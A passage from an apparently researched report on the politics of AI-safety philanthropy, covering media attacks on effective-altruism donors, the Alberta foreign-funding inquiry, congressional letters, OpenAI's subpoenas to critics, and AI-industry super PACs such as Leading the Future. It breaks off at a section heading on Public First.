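Within days, commentators on the left and the right had adopted Politico's account. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) accused the network of creating policies that favoured Silicon Valley. The New American, a right-wing magazine, repeated Politico's list of senators with Horizon fellows and warned about Open Philanthropy's influence. In *Fortune*, Lazzaro presented the fellowships as an example of the technology industry quietly trying to sway officials from the inside.

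Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who became one of the best-known opponents of AI regulation, had made up his mind before Bordelon's article appeared. In June 2023 he was already complaining that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save…’*. Three days after Bordelon's article, he published a long manifesto in praise of technology, according to Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, but the timing doesn't show that the article prompted it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November, Andreessen posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism, a play on effective altruism whose supporters want AI to develop faster. Fortune (2023) took this as a sign that he saw the dispute as one between accelerationists and "doomers". He would very likely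 have opposed regulation even if Politico had never written about the fellows.

In her 2024 Techdirt essay "Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch", the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt cites Bordelon's lobbying story in arguing that effective altruism recruited people through global poverty while its leaders cared most about AI. She also quotes old forum posts. In 2012 William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, wrote that reducing poverty is "dwarfed" by reducing existential risk if one takes the arguments for it seriously. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports work on AI risk, advised being fairly quiet about it in public. The posts show that some leaders thought about which causes would attract newcomers, but they are weaker evidence for Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that the founders planned from the first day to mislead donors. Some of the people she quotes were complaining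 about the practice, and a 2019 guide for members advised mentioning a wide range of causes early so that nobody would feel tricked.

Weiss-Blatt also tried to add up the money, and her total reached $1 billion when she included the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, an online collection of links, she explains that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out the institute's $665 million. Adding it gives about $1.2 billion or $1.5 billion, and the institute accounts for more than half of the lower total. Her figure is far too high as a measure of spending on persuasion because it covers both studying and reducing existential risk, including technical research, which received most of the largest AI grants.

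David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's research and on a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Sacks attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

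The poll can't show that the donors created the fear, because China and the United States also differ in press freedom, economic growth and other things that could affect attitudes to a new technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better objection to Roytburg. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors talk mostly about extinction. If the donors had created the fear, one would expect the public to repeat their arguments. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view.

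Sacks had a little more support for what he said about the media than for what he said about opinion polls. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, from 2025, described fellowships run by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters' salaries at organisations such as Bloomberg, *Time* and the *Guardian*. Open Philanthropy and three other funders with ties to effective altruism support the centre. The fellowships do connect these donors to news coverage, and readers should know about that. But a few journalists' salaries are a very small part of $1 billion, and finding out whether the money affected what they wrote would require comparing their articles with their colleagues'.

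The Examiner also returned to Horizon and CSET, with a new emphasis on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. In 2025 it reported that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Its *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used documents obtained under freedom-of-information law to show that Matheny had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to the Biden White House, where he helped design the controls. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so no donor was paying for his White House work. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and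 senior White House staff. The article acknowledges that donors often give to people who already agree with them.

By 2026 the sums claimed had grown again. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* story about a report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. According to the report, a network centred on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. That is several times Weiss-Blatt's total, and almost certainly includes giving unrelated to AI. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism’s New Kingmakers* (2026) warned that charitable pledges by employees of AI companies could be worth well over $100 billion once the companies go public.

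New critics also repeated the charge about incumbents. In 2023 Raji feared that the donors would help OpenAI and Anthropic by restricting their competitors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a similar complaint, that regulation would favour Anthropic, in an article about the AI industry's hostility to safety advocates. Sacks, who had by then left the White House and started a super PAC, still blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

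### What happened to the fellows, the grantees and the policies

The fellowship continued to grow. By 2025 Horizon had more than 85 fellows and alumni, and in July 2026 Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) was advertising places for the 2027 group in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken Horizon fellows. These figures would not show offices that quietly turned down fellows because of the publicity, but any such losses were too small to stop the programme.

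RAND and CSET attracted more official attention. In a 2024 letter, Cruz demanded documents from RAND and cited Bordelon's articles in the footnotes, a direct link between the reporting and a consequence for a grantee. The letter also distorted Bordelon's reporting. It called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic, although it belongs to neither, and described $16 million in grants to RAND as money for AI risk, although Bordelon had reported that $10 million of it was for biosecurity.

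The effect on policy is harder to trace. Congress did not pass a licensing law, and industry lobbyists had grown much stronger by 2024. Another Politico article that year, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta that included Nvidia, Andreessen's firm and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. It quoted Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had been "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023 but no longer thought Congress needed to crack down on it. Lieu explained that he would need to know which specific harm a law would prevent, and he didn't mention the donors.

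The timing also makes it unlikely that the articles caused the increase in lobbying. ABC News cites a count by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, of 460 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2022. In 2024 there were 462. Most of the organisations therefore began lobbying on AI in the year after ChatGPT's release, and Politico's first story came out in the last quarter of 2023. The counts don't measure spending, so the publicity could still have persuaded some organisations to spend more.

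President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Republican Party had promised this in its platform the previous summer, and it had reasons to oppose the order unrelated to RAND's role in it. The reversal may not last, as Fortune (2026) reported in May that Trump's advisers were close to adopting many of the Biden administration's AI policies.

In 2025 Moskovitz gave up his personal stake in Anthropic, which critics had complained about. He transferred the shares, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. He no longer profits personally, but the charity still gains when Anthropic does. In 2026 the technology news site TNW argued more broadly that money for AI safety depends on the success of the same few companies, whether it comes from founders'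 shares, employees' shares or company budgets.

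## Official inquiries and legal demands aimed at funders and their grantees

Senator Cruz's letter to RAND demanded documents on the basis of a journalist's findings. Other politicians, and at least one company, have made similar demands of donors and grantees working on climate, nuclear weapons and AI. The process usually starts with public information about funding, such as a foundation's grant list, a nonprofit's annual report or an article that puts them together. Somebody with official authority, or with a lawsuit already under way, then uses this information to ask for records. A letter from one member of Congress is only a request, but a public inquiry may have the power to summon witnesses, and a company in a lawsuit can serve a subpoena, a demand for documents that a court can enforce.

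The recipient of a demand has to hire lawyers, search its files and prepare a public answer, whatever the records contain. Those who make the demand pay much less, because taxpayers fund government inquiries and one more subpoena costs a large company relatively little. In the contest model's first example, advocates who spent $4 million had a 10% chance of passing their bill. If a fifth of that budget goes to lawyers instead, the chance falls to about 9%. If half the donors leave because they fear being named next, it falls to 7%. Losing donors can therefore do more damage than legal bills, but it is harder to observe, since donors who decide against a grant seldom announce why.

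### Alberta's inquiry into foreign money

The fullest example comes from Alberta, a Canadian province whose economy depends heavily on the oil sands, deposits of thick, tar-like oil that environmental groups call "tar sands". In 2006 Alberta put a 180-tonne dump truck on the National Mall in Washington as part of a folk festival. The head of the Natural Resources Defense Council's Canadian campaign later called this a pivotal moment because local environmentalists felt that "they've brought this fight to us". By 2008 American and Canadian groups were planning a joint "Tar Sands Campaign". According to the Alberta Inquiry (2021), the planners wanted a coordinating centre that would "remain invisible to the outside" and proposed giving the main foundations some control over it.

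Vivian Krause, a freelance writer, traced grants from American foundations to Canadian environmental groups. Jason Kenney, leader of the United Conservative Party, blamed the groups' campaigns for the slump in the oil industry. In the 2019 Alberta election he promised an inquiry into the campaigns and a "war room" to answer them. He won, and in July he said the inquiry would "follow the money trail" and find out whether anyone had broken the law.

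The government appointed Steve Allan, a forensic accountant from Calgary, as commissioner. *In Case You Missed It*, a summary under his name, confirms that the inquiry started from Krause's material. The accounting firm Deloitte checked her sources and found several more organisations. The government also told Allan to study investigations elsewhere, and he reviewed a 2014 report by the Republican staff of a US Senate committee alleging that a "club of billionaires" controlled the environmental movement.

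Corporate Ethics International helped the case against the campaigners by boasting on its website in 2016 that the campaign had helped to unseat the Conservatives in Alberta and nationally. The group had received $380,000 from the Tides Foundation for coordination and other campaign costs. After that claim, any conservative government that took office would have had a reason to investigate, even if it cared nothing about pipelines.

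Allan held no public hearings. He interviewed more than 100 people, invited written submissions, and sent notices to organisations he might criticise so they could respond. He had the power to subpoena people and records but didn't use it, mainly because of the time and cost and because many parties were outside Alberta. The Narwhal reported that the government extended his deadline four times and raised his budget from $2.5 million to $3.5 million.

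The government also changed what Allan had to find out. According to the law firm Miller Thomson, his first mandate was to determine whether hostile foreign organisations had funded Canadian groups that spread false or misleading information, while the final version said only that the recipients "may include" such groups. Allan concluded that he did not have to decide whether any group had misled the public. Published accounts disagree on this point. The Canadian Press' *Alberta inquiry finds no wrongdoing in anti-oilsands campaign despite foreign funds* (2021) stated that the campaigns had not spread misinformation, while the summary under Allan's name, to which the government holds the copyright, refers to a "campaign of misinformation".

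The report, which the government published in October 2021, named 21 organisations that had taken part in the campaigns, 13 that had funded them and two that had passed money on. The funders, all but one of them based in the United States, included the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Hewlett and Packard foundations. Allan wrote that he had found no suggestion of wrongdoing by anybody and that the groups had "exercised their rights of free speech". He thought the campaigns had contributed to the industry's troubles, but he could not find that they alone had caused any delay or cancellation, because the price of oil had fallen by almost half from 2014.

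He did criticise the environmental groups. He accepted that many were honestly worried about climate change, but thought they also moved from cause to cause to keep themselves funded and relied too much on urgent, extreme claims. He recommended that charities disclose as much as companies do. There is a reasonable argument for this, since foreign donations to Canadian charities tripled in eight years to $2.4 billion in 2018, and outsiders often cannot tell what the money pays for. In late 2021, Miller Thomson saw no sign that the province would adopt his recommendations on charities.

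The energy minister, Sonya Savage, kept accusing the groups after the report cleared them. AlbertaPolitics.ca (2021), a critical blog, quotes her telling reporters that the campaigns were not illegal but that most Albertans would call them wrong.

The inquiry brought the groups two years of letters and legal work. Ecojustice, an environmental law charity, asked a court in February 2021 to quash the inquiry as unlawful and biased. The court let the inquiry continue that May, according to an Ecojustice timeline (2021). In late June, Environmental Defence received formal notice that the inquiry's report would probably include findings about it. The David Suzuki Foundation's joint statement, *Commissioner Allan's final report proves the inquiry was a pointless but dangerous political stunt*, called the process long, arduous and one-sided.

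Several groups also told Allan that the inquiry might discourage people from speaking about oil and gas. He replied that nothing in his report should limit anybody's freedom of expression. This doesn't answer the objection, because the groups were worried about being investigated as well as about the findings. There is little public evidence of what the groups paid their lawyers, or that any foundation cut its Canadian grants because of the inquiry, so the effect on donors is plausible but unmeasured.

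### The war room's budget against the donors' grants

Alberta's government funded the Canadian Energy Centre, known as the "war room", to counter a campaign against the province's oil and gas that had foreign donors. Deloitte estimated that foreign donors gave $1.28 billion for environmental work in Canada between 2003 and 2019. Based on a keyword search of the grant descriptions, it identified $54.1 million, about 4% of the total, as funding for work against Alberta's oil and gas. That averages about $3.2 million a year. The government's inquiry into the grants cost more than that annual average, not counting spending on the war room.

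The government gave the war room a budget of up to $30 million a year, more than nine times the yearly grants. That ratio depends on the war room's budget and on the estimate of the grants, which Deloitte said totaled between $37.5 million and $58.9 million. The CBC opinion column *$3.5-million provincial inquiry into 'anti-Alberta' activities struggles to find a bad guy* reported that the government had cut the war room's budget to $12 million a year.

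| Foreign grants counted, 2003–2019 | Average per year | War room at $30 million a year | War room at $12 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's low estimate, $37.5 million | $2.2 million | 13.6 times the grants | 5.4 times |
| Matching grant descriptions, $54.1 million | $3.2 million | 9.4 times | 3.8 times |
| Deloitte's high estimate, $58.9 million | $3.5 million | 8.7 times | 3.5 times |
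| All foreign gifts for environmental work in Canada, $1.28 billion | $75 million | 0.4 times | 0.2 times |

The true figure for the war room probably lies between the two budgets. A National Observer column claimed that the war room had received nearly as much public money in two years as the groups had received from abroad in two decades, which implies about $25 million a year for the war room.

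Allan warned that the foreign total was probably understated. Deloitte had examined only the 31 largest environmental groups and six legal groups, and when one Canadian charity passes a foreign gift to another, the second charity's accounts no longer show it as foreign. In his executive summary, Allan applies the warning to the $1.28 billion, but the Government of Alberta also applies it to the $54.1 million. That is partly fair, because a grant for a group's general costs can pay for a pipeline campaign that the grant's description never mentions. Allan said that tracing the money exactly would have required questioning donors and recipients under oath, which he considered beyond a provincial inquiry's resources. But to match a war room on $30 million a year, the grants would have had to total about $510 million, more than nine times the $54.1 million Deloitte found.

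The comparison has other faults. The grants end in 2019, the year the war room began, and the average does not show whether donors gave much more in some years. The war room also promoted Canadian oil to audiences abroad, so it did not spend all its money answering environmentalists. But the ratio leaves out oil companies' advertising and at least $26.7 million that foreign donors gave to conservative and market-oriented charities that supported the oil sands.

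The war room would be weak evidence of standing opposition, because Kenney proposed it to counter the environmental groups. It also seems to have spent its money badly. Allan wrote that it had come under "almost universal criticism" in his interviews. Strong supporters of the industry had liked the name "war room", but sceptics and undecided people had been highly critical. He thought that having three cabinet ministers as its board seriously compromised its credibility, and that its reputation might be "damaged beyond repair". Its chief executive, Tom Olsen, replied that it welcomed constructive criticism but was disappointed that the commission had not contacted it.

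Allan still wanted a campaign to rebrand Canadian energy, but one led by the industry. For donors, his criticism means that nine dollars of opposing spending can do much less damage than the amount suggests. Timing also helped the campaigners, because the federal government had rejected the Northern Gateway pipeline, one of their main targets, in 2016, three years before the war room opened.

### The Ploughshares Fund and the Iran nuclear deal

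American politicians made a similar accusation against a nuclear funder in 2016. The Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works only on reducing nuclear threats, had supported groups that favoured the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Opponents of the deal failed to block it in Congress in September 2015. In May 2016 the *New York Times Magazine* published a profile of Ben Rhodes, an adviser to President Obama, that described how the White House had promoted the deal. The administration named Ploughshares as one of the groups that had helped.

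An Associated Press story, carried by the Daily Hampshire Gazette, took its details of Ploughshares' funding from the fund's own 2015 annual report. Ploughshares had given National Public Radio (NPR) $100,000 that year for reporting on nuclear security, including Iran's programme. In the annual report, the fund's board chair credited civil society with an "absolutely critical role" in the victory. The fund had also made a video called "How we won".

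Congress first directed its questions at the White House. The record of the House Oversight Committee's 17 May hearing, *White House Narratives on the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2016), includes the magazine profile and a letter from the president's lawyer. The administration refused to let Rhodes testify, citing executive privilege, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

Mike Pompeo, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Ploughshares' president, Joe Cirincione, in August. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Probes White House-Linked Campaign to Deceive Media on Iran Nuclear Deal* (2016) quotes the letter at length. Pompeo put the fund's gifts to NPR at $700,000 over several years and complained that neither side had disclosed them when Cirincione spoke on NPR in March 2015. He also asked whether the White House had given Cirincione talking points. The letter came from one member,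 although the conservative outlet's headline described it as an investigation by Congress. Pompeo had been asking about the subject since NPR cancelled an interview with him.

The Ploughshares Fund replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that foundations commonly pay for coverage of neglected subjects and that its grants had no influence on what NPR broadcast. It added that it had promoted negotiations with Iran long before Obama took office. NPR's ombudsman, Elizabeth Jensen, rejected the main charge, that NPR took money for favourable coverage, writing, "That did not happen", though she advised the network to consider avoiding such grants, according to the Associated Press' *NPR ombudsman has issues with funding by pro-Iran deal group*. Pompeo never produced evidence of a bribe, but he was right that NPR should have told listeners about the money.

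The Iran nuclear deal had already survived its vote in Congress, so the controversy could not undo the result the Ploughshares Fund had paid for. The fund's reputation was still easy to attack years later. In January 2020 Pompeo, by then secretary of state, said again that NPR had received undisclosed money from Ploughshares, and the fund repeated its 2016 reply. Disclosing the funding on air in March 2015 would have removed the strongest part of his complaint.

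### Two letters about AI safety organisations

On 14 December 2023 the leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, lists six signatories: three Republicans, including the chairman, Frank Lucas, and three Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren. They objected that NIST had announced no competition for its planned research grants, and warned that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy".

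Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* connected the letter to a planned partnership with RAND and mentioned RAND's ties to effective altruism, but the lawmakers' main complaint would apply to any recipient chosen without a competition. NIST told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. Its spokeswoman did not say whether officials had told the committee's staff in November that NIST planned to work with RAND. RAND may have lost a grant because of the letter, or NIST may have followed a process it would have had to follow anyway.

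Cruz sent his second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published that December, to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, on 21 November 2024. He asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of Open Philanthropy's British grantees, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organisation to register and disclose who pays them. Cruz argued that the Centre had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum, lobbied policymakers and helped to shape NIST's draft guidance. It was also about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. He gave the Justice Department until 12 December to provide the Centre's registration date and any correspondence with it about the law since January 2023.

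The letter contains stronger evidence of the Centre's political work than of its acting for a foreign principal. Under the law as Cruz quotes it, an organization can qualify as an agent by acting at a foreign principal's direction or receiving most of its money from one, among other ways. He offered evidence that the Centre's officers were mostly foreign, that its American branch had only a "virtual office", and that it collaborated on research with the British institute. He didn't show that the British government directed or paid for the lobbying, and he didn't discuss the Centre's donors. Much of his evidence about the Centre's activities came from its own annual report.

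Cruz also thought that Europeans were using fear of AI to bring heavy regulation and censorship to the United States, and he called the Centre's interest in unemployment and inequality "left-wing social policy". A group that worked on AI with a European government would probably have attracted his attention even if its donors had been discreet.

The Centre said it knew of the request. The Biden administration left office less than six weeks after Cruz's deadline, and the Justice Department does not appear to have taken public action. Even so, FedScoop and other outlets reported that a senator was asking whether the Centre had broken the law, and such coverage may be enough to make a cautious congressional office decline a meeting.

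Opponents can sometimes get records without a senator's help. Freedom-of-information law, which the Washington Examiner used for its article on CSET, covers the government's files. Those files will include records of any grantee that works closely with officials, even if the grantee's own files are private.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of a lawsuit brought against it by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival, xAI. OpenAI was also trying to become a more conventional for-profit business at the time. One of the nonprofits was Encode, a small group that had opposed the restructuring and supported SB 53, a California bill requiring large AI companies to publish safety information and protect whistleblowers. Another was The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and whose only employee is its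 founder, Tyler Johnston. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that Johnston learned of his subpoena on 19 August.

A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin of Encode with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. In his account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #15*, the company asked for all his private communications about SB 53. Johnston said that OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices, investors and former employees he had spoken to.

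OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest and accused the groups of dodging questions about who funded them, according to The Decoder. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit and that OpenAI was looking for ties to competitors. He also said that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only commented on how it should fit with other rules.

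Asking about Musk was reasonable, because it would matter to the court and the public if a rival had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. But a list of donors would have answered that question, while messages to legislators about a transparency bill could answer it only indirectly. The breadth of the requests makes it easier to believe Calvin's suspicion that OpenAI wanted to intimidate its critics, but doesn't prove him right, since lawyers often ask for more than they need.

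In 2023, critics accused AI-safety donors of helping OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI suspected a competitor of funding advocates who wanted it regulated. Johnston denied this, saying that his group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and that he would have told OpenAI so if it had simply asked.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 that autumn despite the subpoenas. Calvin had kept quiet about his until then to avoid distracting from the bill. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October. The clearest damage was to The Midas Project, which Johnston said could not get insurance because insurers had read the news coverage. A cost that a foundation-backed think tank would treat as routine may force an organisation with one employee to close.

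The demands also affect donors who have never published a grant list. Even where tax law keeps these donors' names off the public record, the other side in a lawsuit can ask the recipient for them. Donors who gave privately to avoid becoming targets have to consider that the recipient may one day need to name them, or pay a lawyer to argue that it shouldn't have to.

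## The political groups the AI industry formed in 2025

On 25 August 2025, six days after Tyler Johnston learned of OpenAI's subpoena, a group of technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced Leading the Future, a fund of more than $100 million for elections. It would help candidates who favoured light regulation of AI and oppose those who wanted more, using a method the cryptocurrency industry had tried in 2024. Within ten months, people who wanted stricter rules had started two election groups of their own, and the AI company Anthropic was a large donor to one of them.

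### Leading the Future's donors and committees

Four people gave more than 99% of the $75.54 million that Leading the Future's main committee had raised by the end of March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million three days before the announcement and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them in September 2025. The total comes from Transformer's *Leading the Future* and the dates from Citation Needed's page of the same name, both part of online trackers of election money. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among the backers at the launch, but Transformer's list of the committee's top donors doesn't include him. He may have given to another part of the network.

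The network has several super PACs because it supports candidates from both parties. The main one buys no advertisements. It sent $10 million to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and $10 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans. Koltai (2026) reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Think Big's advertisement for a Democrat in Utah praised him for having "fought back against MAGA", the movement behind President Trump, while an advertisement for a Republican in Texas called him a "MAGA warrior". A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising in October 2026 to help candidates who support data centres. It spent $2.51 million, all on one Republican senator, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*.

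The last part, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it does not have to name its donors. It can also buy "issue ads" about a named candidate's record on AI. According to NOTUS, if an ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to report its total income to the tax authorities once a year.

This secrecy matters most for the dispute over OpenAI's role. On 1 June 2026, after employees had complained, OpenAI said publicly that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any view of its operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* then reported a text message from May in which Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, listed OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI.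 OpenAI added that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. It accepts that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, gave advice when the super PAC was starting, but says he is not currently involved.

Leamer may have been calling Brockman's money OpenAI's, which would make his message consistent with the denials. Outsiders can't check, because Build American AI doesn't publish its donors. In September 2026 Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million of his own money, according to a *New York Times* report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

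### Announced money and reported money

Leading the Future has always announced larger sums than its filings show. In January 2026 it said it had raised $125 million and had $70 million in hand. The filings for the end of 2025 show $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in hand across the super PACs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP, mistakenly attributed the $125 million to official filings.

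The nonprofit could have held the missing $20 million in cash. It is less likely to account for the whole $74 million gap in money raised, because it would have had to spend over $50 million of that in about four months. Pledges better explain much of the gap. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, reported in February that the group had "tens of millions of dollars more committed" beyond its $70 million. Andreessen and Horowitz's second $25 million arrived that month, and the total may also have included the $25 million that Brockman later withdrew.

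By April the network was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), though its super PACs had reported about $76 million. The larger figure is useful to a group that wants to frighten politicians, because an opponent who relied on it would prepare for a fund nearly twice as large as the one in the filings.

### The method borrowed from Fairshake

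Cryptocurrency companies and their investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, funded the super PAC Fairshake in the 2024 elections. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million that year, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. Someone familiar with its approach told the *New Yorker* that Fairshake would help politicians who favoured crypto, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost her Senate primary in California, and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of crypto.

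Many of Fairshake's advertisements never mentioned crypto. One called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully". It only had to turn voters against the candidate, so it didn't need to explain why Fairshake had chosen that candidate. Other politicians, who needed to know the reason, could learn it from the news coverage.

A political fund can deter members of Congress with less money than it might seem. As a rough example, $100 million spread over all 435 House seats comes to about $230,000 a seat, which would change very little. The same fund could instead put $10 million into each of any ten races. If 50 members are thinking of sponsoring a strict bill, and the fund will target ten of them but none knows which, each faces a one-in-five chance of a $10 million attack. Some will decide that the bill isn't worth it. The fund may then need to attack only one or two people to make the threat believable,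 and can keep the rest of its money for the next election.

In the contest model, opponents spend money to lower a bill's chance of passing. A fund like Fairshake tries to stop legislators from sponsoring the bill at all, so its spending can badly understate its influence. This works only if the threat is credible, and Fairshake's record makes the threat look more credible than it should. Fairshake won almost every race it entered, but a fund that mostly backs likely winners will have a good record whether or not its money changes the results. Brown might also have lost in Ohio anyway, since Trump won the state easily in 2024.

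Leading the Future copied Fairshake and also hired from it. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt, was Fairshake's spokesman. Lehane had been behind much of the political work of Coinbase, one of Fairshake's main donors. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's advertisements would discuss subjects such as jobs and immigration, even if that meant leaving out AI.

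Its spending follows the same pattern. By late November 2026 the network had spent $29.1 million supporting candidates of both parties and $8.2 million attacking candidates. Nearly all of the $8.2 million was spent against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety law and was running for Congress as a Democrat.

### "A vast force" and the campaign for preemption

Vlasto and Moffatt explained the launch in a joint statement to the *Wall Street Journal*. They said "a vast force" wanted to slow the use of AI, keep American workers from benefiting and create "a patchwork of regulation", and that their own network would be "the counterforce" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*). They named no donor or organisation, so by "a vast force" they could have meant AI-safety foundations, state legislators, trade unions or all of them.

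Their other stated reasons were economic growth and competition with China. The launch announcement promised to oppose policies that would "stifle innovation" or help China gain superiority in AI. Hunt later said the group wanted a national framework that protected consumers without handing the future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers". David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, described the same opponents in similar terms, and the *Journal* expected the group to agree with him on most things.

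The group's most concrete aim was federal preemption, in which a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported the ban, but the Senate removed it after members of both parties objected. Later that year Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for preemption. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that again called for preemption, and Build American AI urged Congress to adopt the framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

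A serious argument for preemption is that companies usually offer the same AI model in every state, so conflicting state laws would force them to build different versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere. Following the strictest rule would let one state's legislature set policy for the whole country. Pigman reported that dozens of states had introduced hundreds of proposals by February 2026. The argument against preemption is that Congress had passed no broad AI law, so removing the states' laws could leave very little in their place. NOTUS's reporters, whom HR NEWS (2026) cites, called the phrase "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws.

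Preemption would also save the industry a great deal of money on politics. Without it, companies must fight bills in fifty states every year. A federal preemption law would end most of those fights and override state laws that advocates had already won.

By June 2026 the network's position had softened. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI law, after it passed, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, despite having spent millions against Bores, the law's author. OpenAI had also softened its position and was arguing that such state laws could become the model for a federal one. But the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, had opposed both laws. Transformer concluded that Leading the Future would find it hard to please both sets of donors.

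### Meta's committees and earlier groups

Meta set up its own committees for state elections. It announced $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a super PAC in California. Two Meta executives run the California super PAC, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* predicted that it would support candidates of either party who oppose AI regulation.

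Meta seems to have used very little of this money. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, found $1.9 million in spending by June 2026, all through two smaller committees in Texas and Illinois. It listed the two larger committees, for which Meta had announced $65 million, as dormant. The tracker may have missed some spending, since state election records are harder to search than federal ones, and it doesn't prominently identify its compilers.

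Andreessen Horowitz was fighting state AI bills before it helped start Leading the Future. In 2024 it led a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models, and the governor vetoed the bill that September. Transformer described the campaign as full of misleading and false claims. Ron Conway, a technology investor who later became one of Leading the Future's donors, also took part. By August 2025 the American Innovators Network was already working in New York, where it planned to spend "north of six figures". A different California bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025, a month after Leading the Future's launch.

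### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gifts

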